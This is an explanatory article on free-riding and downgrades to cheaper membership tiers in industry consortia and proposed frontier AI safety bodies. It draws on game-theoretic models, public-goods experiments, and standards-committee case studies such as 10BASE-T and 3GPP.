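# Free-riding and the move to cheaper participation tiers in shared AI safety arrangements

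## Joint bodies, participation tiers and free-riding

Free-riding means enjoying a jointly produced benefit while contributing less than one's share. It can arise wherever several parties contribute to something that all of them can use, such as a drained meadow, a trade union or a technical standard. It now concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they have begun to set up joint safety bodies and sign common codes. A company can get much of the benefit of such an arrangement while contributing little to it.

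The AI arrangements considered here are the Frontier Model Forum, the Agentic AI Foundation, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and developers' voluntary commitments to governments. All are new, so most of the evidence on how members behave over time comes from older bodies in other industries.

### What a joint body produces and what it costs

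A standards organisation produces specifications that let one company's product work with another's. Members also get influence over which standards the group writes, early access to drafts, staff training, joint marketing, and certification under a shared logo, according to *Value Propositions, Roles and Strategies* (Updegrove, 2007), which draws on work with more than 75 technology consortia.

A safety body also provides tests and information about accidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relays reports, unverified by her outlet, that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify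 outside auditors. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, sometimes under a public regulator. A safety body can also offer reputation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind in July 2026 and expects developers to want its tests because being tested marks a laboratory as important. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him calling this a "prestige kind of asset".

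Dues are the visible part of the price. Most consortia sell membership in participation tiers, that is, classes of membership or commitment with their own price, duties and rights. Updegrove gives a typical ladder, at the prices of 2007:

| Tier | Dues | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | $25,000–50,000, depending on revenue | A board seat or a reasonable chance of one; nominates officers and committee chairs |
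| Technical committee | $15,000–25,000, depending on revenue or type of member | A full vote in technical and marketing work; the class elects three directors |
| Advisory | $10,000 | Takes part in the same work without a vote |
| Informational | $250 | Periodic news, and standards once they are public |

On these figures, two hundred informational members would have to join to replace the fees of one strategic member paying the top rate. Consortia depend on a few large companies for their budgets, especially in the early years. If one of those companies moves to a cheaper tier, recruiting members at the lowest tier will not easily make up the lost income.

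Staff time and travel can cost more than the dues. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC (2026) count four things in the "total cost" of their technical work: direct spending by the national bodies, the Geneva offices (which dues mostly fund), travel, and the value of experts' time in committees at home and abroad. Some consortia let only regular attenders speak or vote, for instance those who came to three of the last four meetings, so members must pay for travel as well as dues to keep their vote. Top tiers may also require members to lend employees. According to OW2's *What is the actual cost of being a Strategic Member*, the consortium's strategic members commit their dues for at least three consecutive years and contribute in other ways, such as by providing full-time staff. Updegrove notes that lending a valued engineer can burden a small company more than the dues.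 Large companies often don't know what they spend. One standards director told him that a proper review of memberships might reveal the full cost and so invite budget cuts.

A safety body asks for two further things, disclosure and restraint. A developer that reports an incident tells its competitors about a failure, and one that holds back a model until it passes a test loses sales in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes contributing resources to a common effort from constraining one's own conduct to reduce a common harm. Hassabis's proposal involves both. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that industry would supply most of the money, which he says must be enough to attract technical talent and pay for large-scale testing. Developers would also submit their models for review up to 30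 days before release, voluntarily at first.

The members that contribute the most resources to a joint body may not be the ones that accept the most limits on their work. A rich developer could pay the highest dues and accept hardly any limits, while a small laboratory could follow every testing rule and pay nothing. If the body exists mainly to prevent accidents, the small laboratory is arguably the better contributor.

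### Three forms of cheap participation

The simplest way for a member to save is to downgrade, which means moving to a tier that requires less money or staff time, or carries fewer obligations. At ISO, which has one member per country, fees differ sharply between tiers. Under its membership manual of about 2014, a full member pays a number of fee units that rises with its country's national income and trade, a correspondent member pays two units, and a subscriber pays half a unit. Only full members take part in governing the organisation. Companies can also save at some consortia that base dues on revenue, by having a subsidiary or division join and pay according to its own revenue alone. Updegrove, in the companion article *Getting the Most from Your Membership*, recommends this as a substantial saving when only a small part of a large corporation is interested in the subject.

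Other members are nominal, meaning that they stay in their tier but do little or none of the work. Updegrove reports that consortia that required members to lend staff have had a mixed record at best. Many members never sent the people they had promised, and the consortia often dropped the requirement. Consortia also struggle to collect enough votes to adopt a specification, even by electronic ballot, although members usually pay more for a tier with voting rights. A membership list doesn't show which members are nominal, so identifying them requires attendance sheets, ballots and a record of who wrote what.

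Some bodies keep such records and use them to downgrade members that haven't chosen to step down. ISO committees have participating members, which must vote, and observers. According to *ISO training on members voting responsibilities short video*, a notice from CYS, the standards body of Cyprus, a participating member becomes an observer in a committee for one year if it misses a single ballot on a draft standard or a periodic review, or more than 20% of the committee's internal ballots.

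The remaining form of limited participation is signing only the lighter part of a code or pledge, which may not charge dues at all. Suppose a code has one chapter on publishing documents and another on halting a release after a failed test. A developer that already publishes such documents can sign the first chapter with almost no extra work, and the public may still count it among the signatories.

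### Which benefits a body can withhold

Whether a member gains by moving to a cheaper tier depends on which benefits it loses. An excludable benefit is one that its producers can withhold from those who do not pay or comply, like the discounted insurance that a trade union offers only to its members. A public good is open to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob, who pays for a streetlight but cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Members can share a club good without using it up, but they can keep outsiders from it, as a cinema does with a film.

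Applied to the likely outputs of an AI safety body, the definitions give roughly this:

| Output | Can the body withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Test methods and standards | Drafts, yes; not the published text |
| Tests of a member's own model | Yes |
| Certificates, logos, approval of auditors | Yes, since the body decides who may use its name |
| Incident reports and warnings | Yes, while the recipients keep them confidential |
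| A vote on the rules | Yes |
| Public trust in the industry | No |
| A lower risk of a serious accident | No |

The last two rows are the main reason for having a safety body, and a developer gets both whether it contributes or not. This meets the encyclopedia's conditions for a free rider problem: the benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a member gives up more by contributing than it gets back, and its decision hardly affects what the others do. With only three founders, the last condition may well fail, since the withdrawal of one could end the project. A simple game makes the reasoning exact.

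Mancur Olson, the economist who wrote the first book-length study of the problem in 1965, suggested attaching private benefits to participation, as the union does with its insurance. Consortia do this through access rules, which tie a benefit such as information, a licence, a vote or a market to a tier or to compliance. The SD Association, the body behind the SD memory card, lets members sign its licence agreement, see documents before release and join test events (*Membership benefits comparison*). The other instrument is a membership condition, which is something a member must do or prove to join or stay, such as ISO's duty to vote.

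Technology and law help determine what a body can withhold. Radio broadcasts used to be open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology made it possible to shut out people who don't pay. Hassabis wants passing the safety tests to eventually become a requirement for selling a frontier model in the United States. Developers would then need the body's approval to sell their frontier models there, but a law or a regulator would have to impose the requirement.

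Restricting benefits to members has two problems. Withholding warnings from outsiders may be harmless for a memory card but not for a dangerous model, because a developer that never heard the warning may cause an accident that hurts everyone. Restricting benefits also doesn't stop members from free-riding. The encyclopedia's example is a tax-funded health service, which could turn patients away but still treats people who evade the tax. Nominal members are in much the same position, because they have full access to the club good but do none of the work.

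Many contributors dislike free-riding, sometimes enough to hold back even when contributing would benefit them overall. A minimum participation rule partly addresses this concern because obligations take effect only once enough members have accepted them. Similarly, ISO and IEC create a new technical committee only if two thirds of the national bodies voting approve and at least five of those in favour say they intend to participate actively.

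### What a downgrade is evidence of

A member that moves to a cheaper tier may be free-riding, or it may have lost interest in the work, run short of money, or come under political or legal pressure to limit its involvement. The joint body's income drops by the same amount in each case, so its accounts can't be used to tell these reasons apart.

A member's behavior after it moves to a cheaper tier is better evidence of free-riding than the move itself. A free rider keeps building to the body's standard or relying on its tests, and it has the means to contribute more. A member that has lost interest stops using the standard and tests, and has probably also cancelled a product line or joined a competing body.

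A member that cannot pay should also show signs such as layoffs or giving up other memberships at the same time, and it should become active again once someone lowers the cost. ISO made it possible to test this in 2014 and 2015, when it let correspondent and subscriber members join up to five committees and vote on their drafts. It intended the offer for national bodies that wanted to take part but could not afford full membership. A body that accepted and then did the work would have shown that it had been held back by a lack of funds rather than a lack of interest.

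Departures caused by political or legal pressure cluster after a lawsuit, an investigation or an election, and members in the same jurisdiction tend to leave together. A member under such pressure has reason to leave even a free tier, because it is worried about being publicly associated with the arrangement.

Members can also become inactive through forgetfulness. Updegrove describes how every consortium has companies that become "lost" each year when their representative changes jobs. Nobody from the company attends meetings or answers the consortium's letters, and eventually its membership lapses. Until then, the company looks exactly like a deliberate nominal member.

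A change in an access rule is perhaps the most informative event. If a body removes a benefit from its cheap tier and members pay to get it back, they wanted the benefit and could afford it. If they leave, lost interest or lack of money is the more likely explanation. This test is imperfect, since a company may pay for one licence it needs and still leave the common work to others. The reasons companies give in public deserve less weight, because nearly all of these cases can be politely described as "changed priorities".

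Calling a member a free rider also requires saying what it should have paid. An advisory member that pays $10,000 and uses only what its tier includes has paid the asking price. Bodies set members' shares in different ways. ISO uses national income and trade, while CalConnect, a consortium for calendar software, charges $10,000 a year to vendors with revenue above $100 million, $4,000 to the smallest vendors and $2,500 to universities. The accusation of free-riding is stronger against a member that breaks a promise, or that drops a contribution it made for years while its use of the product stays the same.

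### The case for cheap tiers

A standard is worth little if few people use it, so a consortium needs adopters as much as money. Some of the adopters it needs most have the least reason to join. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, three consortia (88open, SPARC International and PowerOpen) tried to establish new families of computers against Microsoft's growing dominance. These computers would have been useless without software, so the hardware companies paid very large dues and let software companies join for little or nothing. By Updegrove's account, none of the three had any great success, so cheap entry was not enough, though charging the software companies full price would hardly have helped.

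Cheap tiers also let in universities, consumer groups and small firms that could not otherwise join, and it costs the body almost nothing to let one more member read a document. A newcomer can join at a low tier, see whether the work is good, and move up later. Updegrove advises this approach when the top tier is expensive and the organisation is unproven.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and his complaint is partly about who helps write the rules. A body that only the largest companies could afford to join would make his accusation more credible. Hassabis's proposal exempts start-ups and academic systems from testing, which spares them the cost but does not in itself give them a say in the rules.

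These are good reasons for charging small organisations less money, but weaker reasons for reducing their obligations. Companies can also join to block a standard or to watch a threat develop, and Updegrove finds that the watchers typically choose a lower tier that supplies information without meaningful participation. In a safety scheme, the corresponding danger is adverse selection, in which a lax scheme tends to attract those with the most to hide or the least to offer. A standard loses no value when a university pays $2,500 and a large vendor pays $10,000, but a large developer that joins a safety body on light terms can attach the body's name to its models without reducing the risk they pose.

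## Why members choose the cheapest tier: a model and laboratory tests

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that large groups usually fail to act together to further a shared interest, because each member bears the full burden of its contribution and gets back only a small part of the benefit. The book challenged a common assumption of its time, that people or firms with a shared interest will act together on it.

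In Olson's account, small groups are better at providing a common good. One member may gain so much from the good that it will pay for it alone, and the others notice when somebody stops paying. Olson thought this helped to explain why business lobbies are so well organised, since many industries consist of a few large firms. But even small groups provide too little, because each member stops contributing once another dollar brings it less than a dollar in benefit, ignoring what that dollar would bring the others. The largest members, who gain most from the common good, tend to carry more than their share of the cost.

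James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, also from 1965, dealt with club goods, using a swimming pool as its example. Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year and ten families share it at $1,000 each. An eleventh family would cut each share by about $91 but make the pool a little more crowded, so the ten should admit it if the crowding bothers each of them by less than $91. Buchanan used this comparison to work out how large a club should be. A technical standard hardly gets crowded, so by his reasoning a standards body should admit almost anyone who will pay a share.

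In Buchanan's swimming club, all members pay the same, and anyone who doesn't pay can't swim. Once a club sells a cheaper tier, members can pay less without leaving, so the free-riding problem Olson described returns within the club.

### Ten firms and two tiers

Suppose ten equal firms run a joint body. Each firm chooses the full tier, with dues of 10, or the basic tier, with dues of 2. The body spends all the dues on shared work, and each unit spent is worth 0.3 to every firm. Each unit a firm pays therefore produces a total benefit of 3.

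If all ten pay in full, the body collects 100. Each firm receives 0.3 × 100 = 30, pays 10 and nets 20. If one firm downgrades, the body collects 92 and each firm receives 27.6. The firm that downgraded pays 2 and nets 25.6, while the other nine net 17.6 each. Downgrading therefore gains the firm 5.6 and costs the others 21.6 in total.

A firm that downgrades saves 8 in dues and loses 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 in benefits, so it gains 5.6 however many others have already downgraded. Every firm therefore has the same reason to downgrade. When all have done so, the body collects 20, and each firm receives 6 and nets 4 instead of 20.

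With an access rule added to the model, basic members receive only a fraction *a* of the benefit, perhaps because they see drafts late or can't use the testing service. The first firm to downgrade then nets 27.6*a* − 2. This is less than 20 if *a* is below 22/27.6, or about 0.80, so the body can make the first downgrade unprofitable by withholding slightly more than a fifth of the benefit from basic members.

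A firm may still gain by downgrading later. With *k* firms in the full tier, each nets 2.4*k* − 4, and one that downgrades nets *a*(2.4*k* + 3.6) − 2. As *k* falls, the body does less work and has less to withhold, but downgrading still saves a firm 8 in dues. The table compares staying with downgrading for several values of *k*.

| Full members before the decision | Net if the firm stays | Net if it downgrades, *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.79 | *a* = 0.5 |
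|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| 9 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | −1.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

At *a* = 0.79, if all ten firms start in the full tier, each does better by staying, by a margin of 0.2. But if one firm leaves for any reason, such as a budget cut or a forgotten renewal, each of the other nine does better by downgrading (17.9 against 17.6). The next departure increases the gain from downgrading, and the remaining firms follow until all ten are in the basic tier and net 2.7 each, nine of them having downgraded only because another firm did.

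At *a* = 0.5 the body can survive many more departures. Full members stay as long as at least four of them remain, and basic members would then gain by moving back to the full tier. With exactly three full members, a full member gains 0.2 by downgrading and a basic member gains 1.0 by upgrading (5.6 against 4.6), so the outcome depends largely on who moves first.

Under both versions of the rule, "all basic" is also stable (bottom row). When every firm is in the basic tier, one that upgrades alone nets −1.6, down from 2.7 under the milder version or 1.0 under the harsher one. Only an extremely harsh rule, with *a* below about 0.07, would lead a firm to upgrade alone. An access rule can therefore maintain a good state but can't normally create one. If every firm is in the basic tier, the rule also leaves them worse off, since each nets 1.0 under the harsher version and would net 4 with no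 rule.

### Board seats and minimum participation

Private benefits for full members, such as a board seat, can move firms out of the bad state. If full membership also gives each firm a benefit worth *b* to it alone, then without any access rule a firm pays in full whenever *b* exceeds 5.6, whatever the others do. With *a* = 0.5, a benefit of just over 2.6 is enough to bring in the first firm, and the rest then follow because each needs a smaller benefit than the first did.

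This is an example of Olson's selective incentive, but its effect is limited because a board has few seats. If ten full members compete for five seats on equal terms, each has a 50% chance of getting one. Without an access rule, a seat would then have to be worth more than 11.2, which is more than the full dues, to keep them as full members. Early access to drafts or a certificate may work better, because the body can give these to every full member.

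Suppose instead that, under a minimum participation rule, full dues apply only if all ten firms accept them, and otherwise every firm pays basic dues. A firm now gets 20 if it signs along with the rest and 4 if it refuses. It can no longer refuse and still benefit from the others' full dues. Signing is also safe, because a firm that signs owes only basic dues if any other firm refuses.

A rule that every firm must join lets any firm block the agreement, including one that wants the body to fail. Firms may also doubt that the rule would be enforced. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would net 4 each by giving up but 17.6 each by dropping the rule and going ahead, so they would be tempted to go ahead. A tenth firm that foresees this will refuse and collect 25.6.

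In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) worked out what this kind of reasoning leads to. In their game, players first announce whether they are willing to join an organisation that punishes any member who holds back contributions. The organisation forms only if all the willing players then vote for it. Finally, everyone decides how much to contribute to a public good. Outsiders benefit from the good like everyone else, but they face no punishment and pay none of the organisation's running costs.

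Kosfeld and colleagues use *s\** for the smallest size at which an organisation's members earn more than they would without one. Larger organisations are possible, but a member can always leave, expecting the rest to carry on. At exactly *s\**, no member can expect this, because the rest would do better to disband if one left. If players care only about their own payoffs and are never indifferent between two choices, exactly *s\** of them join and the others free-ride. Kosfeld and colleagues relate this result to Scott Barrett's 1994 finding that self-enforcing environmental treaties may have only a small number of signatories.

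In the ten-firm example without an access rule, *s\** is four. If three firms paid in full, each would net 3.2, less than the 4 each gets when all pay basic dues. If four paid in full, each would net 5.6, and the six outsiders would net 13.6 each. A minimum participation rule on its own may thus secure only a small part of the gains from full cooperation.

The minimum participation rule and the access rule work better together than alone. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the obligation to pay full dues starts once four firms have accepted it. A firm that signs when fewer than three others have signed loses nothing, because the obligation never starts. If exactly three others have signed, signing raises the firm's net payoff from 1.0 to 5.6. If four others have signed, it nets 8.0 by signing and 5.8 by staying in the basic tier, and the advantage of signing grows with each further signature. No firm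 can lose by signing, so the minimum participation rule can get the body started and the access rule can then draw in the remaining firms.

### Where the example fails

A wide margin matters more than the example with equal firms suggests, because real firms differ and some will be closer to downgrading than others. At *a* = 0.79, a firm that valued each unit of dues at 0.29 instead of 0.30 would prefer the basic tier, and its downgrade would lead the others to follow. At *a* = 0.5, a firm would have to value each unit at less than 0.15 before it downgraded from a body of ten full members, and the others would stay.

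Inequality can also help a body survive, as Olson expected. A firm that values each unit at more than 1 gains from paying in full even if nobody else does. Suppose one large firm values a unit at 1.1 and nine small ones value it at 0.3, with no access rule. The large firm nets 20.8 by paying 10, compared with 20 if it paid only 2. The small firms each pay 2 and net 6.4. This arrangement is stable, but the shared work depends on one firm's budget, and if that firm loses interest, every member pays only basic dues.

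Choosing a low tier is harder to call free-riding when a firm gains little from the work. If all ten members paid in full, a firm that valued each unit at 0.1 would only get back what it put in. It would have good reason to ask for a lower price, and so would the others to agree if they would otherwise lose its whole contribution.

Some benefits can't be withheld from anyone, which limits the body's choice of *a*. If half of the benefit reaches every firm whatever it pays, *a* cannot fall below 0.5. If more than about 80% does, no access rule can stop even the first downgrade. Firms may then prefer to leave. After one firm leaves, the other nine pay 90 in dues, which gives each of them a benefit of 27. If the firm that left still receives more than 74% of that benefit, it does better than the 20 it netted as a full member. A safety body whose main product is a lower risk of accidents could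 well be in this range. It would have to rely on private benefits, minimum participation rules or an outside authority that makes membership compulsory.

The example also assumes that benefits rise steadily with dues. But some work has no value until it is complete, such as a test facility that needs 60 in dues to open. If the body collects exactly 60, each full member knows that its own downgrade would close the facility. The firms therefore have a stronger reason to keep paying than in the example, although each would still prefer that the others pay enough for it to downgrade without closing the facility.

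### Who joins a standards organisation

*Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations* (Fiedler, Larrain and Prüfer, 2023) presents a model in which firms have different reasons to join. Innovators own patented technologies of varying quality. Implementers make products that follow the standard, and some have a stronger market position than others.

An innovator chooses whether to join and then whether to be active. Active members put effort into committees and lobbying, get their technology into the standard and split the royalties equally. Passive members pay for membership, attend and learn from the active ones. A passive member's payoff is *α*(*Q* − *R*) − *F*, where *α* measures the value of learning, *Q* is the combined quality of the technologies in the standard, *R* is the quality of the member's own technology and *F* is the cost of membership. An active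 member learns in the same way from the other active members, and its payoff also includes its share of the royalties minus the cost of its effort.

When being an active member takes little effort, every innovator joins. As it takes more, firms with middling technology drop out first, because their technology is unlikely to earn enough royalties to justify the effort and they already know much of what they could learn at meetings. Firms with weak technology stay as passive members because they have the most to learn. If being active takes still more effort, so few active members remain that the weak firms leave too. When no firm finds it worthwhile to be active, the organisation has no members.

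Passive membership in this model resembles a cheap tier or nominal membership, but it is not always free-riding, since a small firm that attends to learn may have nothing worth contributing. The free-rider problem arises when an innovator chooses between active and passive membership, because becoming active gives the others more to learn from without helping the innovator learn more. In the model, unlike in the ten-firm example, rising demands on full members may also drive some firms out altogether instead of into a cheaper tier. According to Fiedler and colleagues, this may explain why Blind and Thumm (2004) found firms with many patents less likely to join standards organisations, while other studies find large innovators at the centre of them.

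The model also includes a minimum participation rule in the by-laws, under which the standard collapses unless a share *λ* of all implementers adopts it. The innovators set one royalty rate for everybody, so they must keep it low enough that the weakest implementer whose adoption they need can break even. If *λ* is higher, they need weaker implementers to adopt, so the rate falls for everybody. Strong implementers gain most from the cut because they pay royalties on more sales.

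At first the lower royalty helps the industry as a whole, because more firms use the standard. But innovators earn less, and as *λ* rises further, some stop being active and withdraw their technology. This makes the standard worse, and the loss of quality can eventually outweigh the gain from wider use. Industry profits therefore rise and then fall as implementers gain control. Welfare does too, because the model assumes that consumers' gains move with industry profits. The paper's numerical example has ten innovators and twenty implementers. Requiring innovators to serve fewer than 13 implementers changes nothing, because they would choose to serve that many anyway. Beyond that, higher requirements raise implementers' profits, but at 17 no innovator can cover its costs and the market collapses.

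A similar problem could arise for a safety code that takes effect only if many developers sign it. Its terms would have to be lenient enough for the least willing developer whose signature it needed, and the same terms would apply to every other signatory. Its drafters would have to decide how much strictness to give up to gain one more signatory.

Fiedler and colleagues also explain why they left out the realistic possibility that the best innovators have the best alternatives elsewhere. If the strongest innovator leaves, the standard loses quality, and the next strongest may then find it unprofitable to stay. The standard could lose its members one after another, starting with the strongest. In the ten-firm example every departure does the same damage, but in a body of unequal firms, losing one leading contributor may do more damage than losing several small ones.

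The paper uses no data of its own. The authors designed the model to reproduce patterns others had observed, so its agreement with those patterns is weak evidence that the model is correct. Their research centre received money from Qualcomm, which earns large sums from patents in mobile standards and might welcome the conclusion that implementers can have too much control. The authors state that the funding did not affect their work.

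### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested much of this reasoning with paid volunteers. In the standard experiment, the public goods game, each player divides some money between a private account and a group account that benefits every player. The ten-firm example without an access rule has the same structure.

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, ran a public goods game with 128 undergraduates at Brown University, in eight sessions of 16. In each of 15 periods, a player received 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar put in the group account paid 0.2 dollars to each of the 16 players. A player who gave a dollar lost 80 cents, while the group gained overall. With no way to respond to free riders, players gave 67% of their money in the first period, 31% in the third and 8% in the last. This decline suggests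 that many people cooperate at first and stop when others don't contribute.

In other rounds of the experiment, players could vote after each period to expel one another. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person moved for the rest of the game to a second group, where players received only 5 experimental dollars a period and had no votes. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar. Players who had just played without expulsion now gave 83% at first and about 98% by the twelfth period. In sessions that played the expulsion game twice, every remaining member gave everything in periods 10 to 13 of the second game.

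Expulsion is close to an access rule with *a* set at zero, and much of its effect came from the threat. In nearly all sessions the group expelled between one and four of its 16 members. Players could see how many votes each person had received, so a few votes served as a warning. Contributions were already higher in the first period, before anyone had been expelled.

Expulsion also lost the group some contributions, since most of those expelled had been giving something, on average just over 6 out of 10. Their departure cost each remaining member about 1.20 a period if they would have gone on giving as much. Purely selfish players would never have paid for a vote if they all knew that everyone else was selfish too, so some players must have cared about more than money, or believed that others did.

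The threat has to last to keep contributions up. In the working paper of the same title, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) reported an exceptionally sharp fall in contributions in the final period, when no vote could follow. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a version in which players could expel others only once, after round 5. Some groups also voted after round 10 on whether to punish the remaining members, and this further threat raised contributions before the vote.

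Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to be subject to sanctions. They put 84 participants into seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Players then contributed to their community's common account, and the experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among that community's members. In the community with sanctions, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

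Only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and they earned 39 tokens, against 44 for the rest. By the last round, 93% had chosen it. Its members then contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few in the community without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 42. The original abstract, reprinted in Giberson (2006), calls the sanctioning institution the "undisputed winner" of the competition.

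A much larger replication supports a slightly weaker claim. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the preregistered criteria. In Oxford only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning community's earnings were not significantly higher. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate well either, since more than half of the players in every laboratory chose them in the first round.

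Players in one community could not free-ride on the other. Each community kept the proceeds of its own account, so players who avoided sanctions also gave up the contributions that sanctions produced. In contrast, a basic member in the ten-firm example still receives part of what full members pay for, and an outsider still benefits when other companies prevent accidents. The experiment therefore supports strict rules where a body can withhold its benefits, but it is much less relevant to benefits that reach everyone.

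Kosfeld and colleagues tested the harder case, in which outsiders do benefit. Groups of four played the institution game for 20 rounds at the University of Amsterdam. Each player had 20 points a round, and an organisation cost 2 points to run. In one treatment each point contributed was worth 0.4 to every player, so *s\** was three, and in the other it was worth 0.65, so *s\** was two. The experimenters simplified the rules so that members automatically contributed everything.

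The temptation to stay out was large. With the return at 0.4, if three players joined and one stayed out, each member would earn about 23.3 points and the outsider would earn 44. If all four joined, each would earn 31.5. With no organisation and no contributions, each would keep 20. Three selfish players should therefore accept an arrangement that gives them 23.3 points instead of 20, and the fourth should stay out to earn 44 instead of 31.5.

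Players mostly turned down organisations that would have paid them more than having none, apparently because somebody else would have gained still more without contributing. Their answers to questions about their expectations suggest that these refusals weren't a failure of coordination. Groups formed an organisation in 43% of rounds at the lower return and 61% at the higher, and about three quarters of these organisations included all four players. Groups learned to use these refusals, and by the final rounds between 70% and 100% of them had an organisation.

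Such refusals make a high minimum participation rule more credible than the theory of selfish players predicts, because someone who expects the others to reject a partial deal has good reason to join. But the refusals also left many groups with no organisation for many rounds. In an AI safety body, this would mean a period without common tests or incident reports while the founders waited for a missing competitor to join.

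### From students to firms

None of these experiments involved companies, and the payments were small. A participant in the Amsterdam study earned about €24 in two hours. Firms have budgets, lawyers and shareholders, and they might weigh the payoffs less emotionally than students do. If so, the prediction that assumes selfish players should fit firms better, and partial bodies with many free riders should be more common among them than in the laboratory.

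Competition could lead a developer to reject a partial agreement even if its managers have no feelings about fairness, because a developer that pauses a release for safety tests loses customers to one that doesn't. In the model that Kosfeld and colleagues use, players lose utility when others earn more than they do, and a firm worried about its market share would behave similarly. The paper also mentions reactions to the United States' withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In 2006 a Dutch government advisory council cited the absence of large countries such as the United States as one reason not to hold too tightly to the protocol's criteria. Australia's environment minister had said in 2001 that he did not think the protocol would succeed without the Americans. His remark may have had as much to do with whether the protocol would work as with fairness, and both he and the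 council were talking about governments rather than companies.

Players in the expulsion experiment saw how much everyone had given in the current period and the two before it, and those in the sanctions experiment saw each member's latest contribution before they punished anyone. Members of a real consortium seldom know this about each other, as the problem of nominal members shows. A body that can't observe effort could expel the wrong firm or nobody. Effort is even harder to observe in a safety body, because a developer can run a required test carelessly and still report having run it.

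*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world, and found that punishment of people who had contributed, not just of free riders, was widespread. Firms may have stronger motives than the student participants to punish contributors, because an expulsion can remove a competitor. If a consortium's largest members could vote out others without a clear test of misconduct, they could use that power against competitors, and the consortium might face an antitrust complaint.

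The results also depend on exactly how much punishment costs. Lo Iacono and colleagues note that the original experiment's prices, such as spending one token to take three from another participant, were rather arbitrary, and that nobody knows how expensive punishment can become before the sanctioning group loses its advantage. Removing somebody cost almost nothing in the expulsion experiment, but a new safety body that expelled one of its few large members would lose much of its budget and perhaps access to the most important models it was meant to test.

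The experiments give good reason to expect that voluntary contributions decay when free-riding has no consequences, and that a credible threat of exclusion can stop the decay, at least among equals who can see each other's contributions. They offer little guidance on how large the effect would be among companies of very different sizes. The drop in contributions in the last period may be the result that applies best to companies, because it doesn't require participants to care about fairness. A firm that expects to leave a market, or a body that expects a regulator to replace it, has little future cooperation to protect.

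## Who does the work in standards committees: Ethernet, 3GPP and OASIS

Companies that write an open technical standard can't stop others from using it once it is published. In *Free-ridership in the standards-setting process*, Weiss and Toyofuku (1996) looked for free-riding in the case of 10BASE-T, the standard for running Ethernet office networks over telephone-type wire. A committee of the IEEE, an association of engineers, wrote the standard, and manufacturers could build to it without joining the committee, whereas Bluetooth licenses its technology only to members.

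Weiss and Toyofuku set criteria for free-riding and collected data to check whether 10BASE-T met them, rather than assuming free-riding because the standard was open. They found it both in the development of the standard and in the later market for products built to it. A company can free-ride during development by sitting on a committee while others do the drafting, or in the market by staying off the committee and selling equipment once the standard is finished. Spring and Weiss (1994), in *Financing the Standards Development Process*, write that Weiss and Toyofuku's work aimed to find out who bears most of the costs of a standard and who gains most from it.

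*The structure of IT standardization* (Oksala, Rutkowski and colleagues, 1996) cites a conservative estimate of about $10 million for a single Ethernet standard. Bradner (1996) reports that more than a hundred companies were making 10BASE-T equipment by January 1996. If the 10BASE-T standard cost $10 million and a hundred manufacturers had split it equally, each would have paid $100,000. A company that paid a tenth of the total would have covered its own share and those of nine competitors.

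Some companies could still have had good reason to pay. A manufacturer that expects to sell a lot of equipment may gain more from the standard than the whole committee costs it, as Olson's argument about large members implies. It can also steer the design towards what it already makes well, and begin developing products while outsiders wait for the text. But free riders reduce these gains by competing with the companies that did the work. Bradner credits the number of manufacturers with keeping prices low, which presumably reduced the contributors' profits.

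The 10BASE-T case is evidence that free-riding happened, but not that it did much harm. The committee finished the standard and the industry adopted it widely. Measuring the harm would require knowing what a better-funded committee would have produced, or finding projects that nobody started because every company was waiting for another to pay, and one successful standard can't show either. Spring and Weiss were concerned with the same gap when they tried to separate the standards work that companies will finance from the work they will under-provide without government help.

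### The working minority at 3GPP

3GPP, the Third Generation Partnership Project, writes standards for mobile telephone networks. Regional standards organisations from Europe, Asia and North America created it in 1998, at first to develop UMTS, a system that carried data as well as speech. 3GPP's meeting documents are public and list the firms that took on each piece of work. *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2014) uses these documents to study who contributed between 2000 and 2003.

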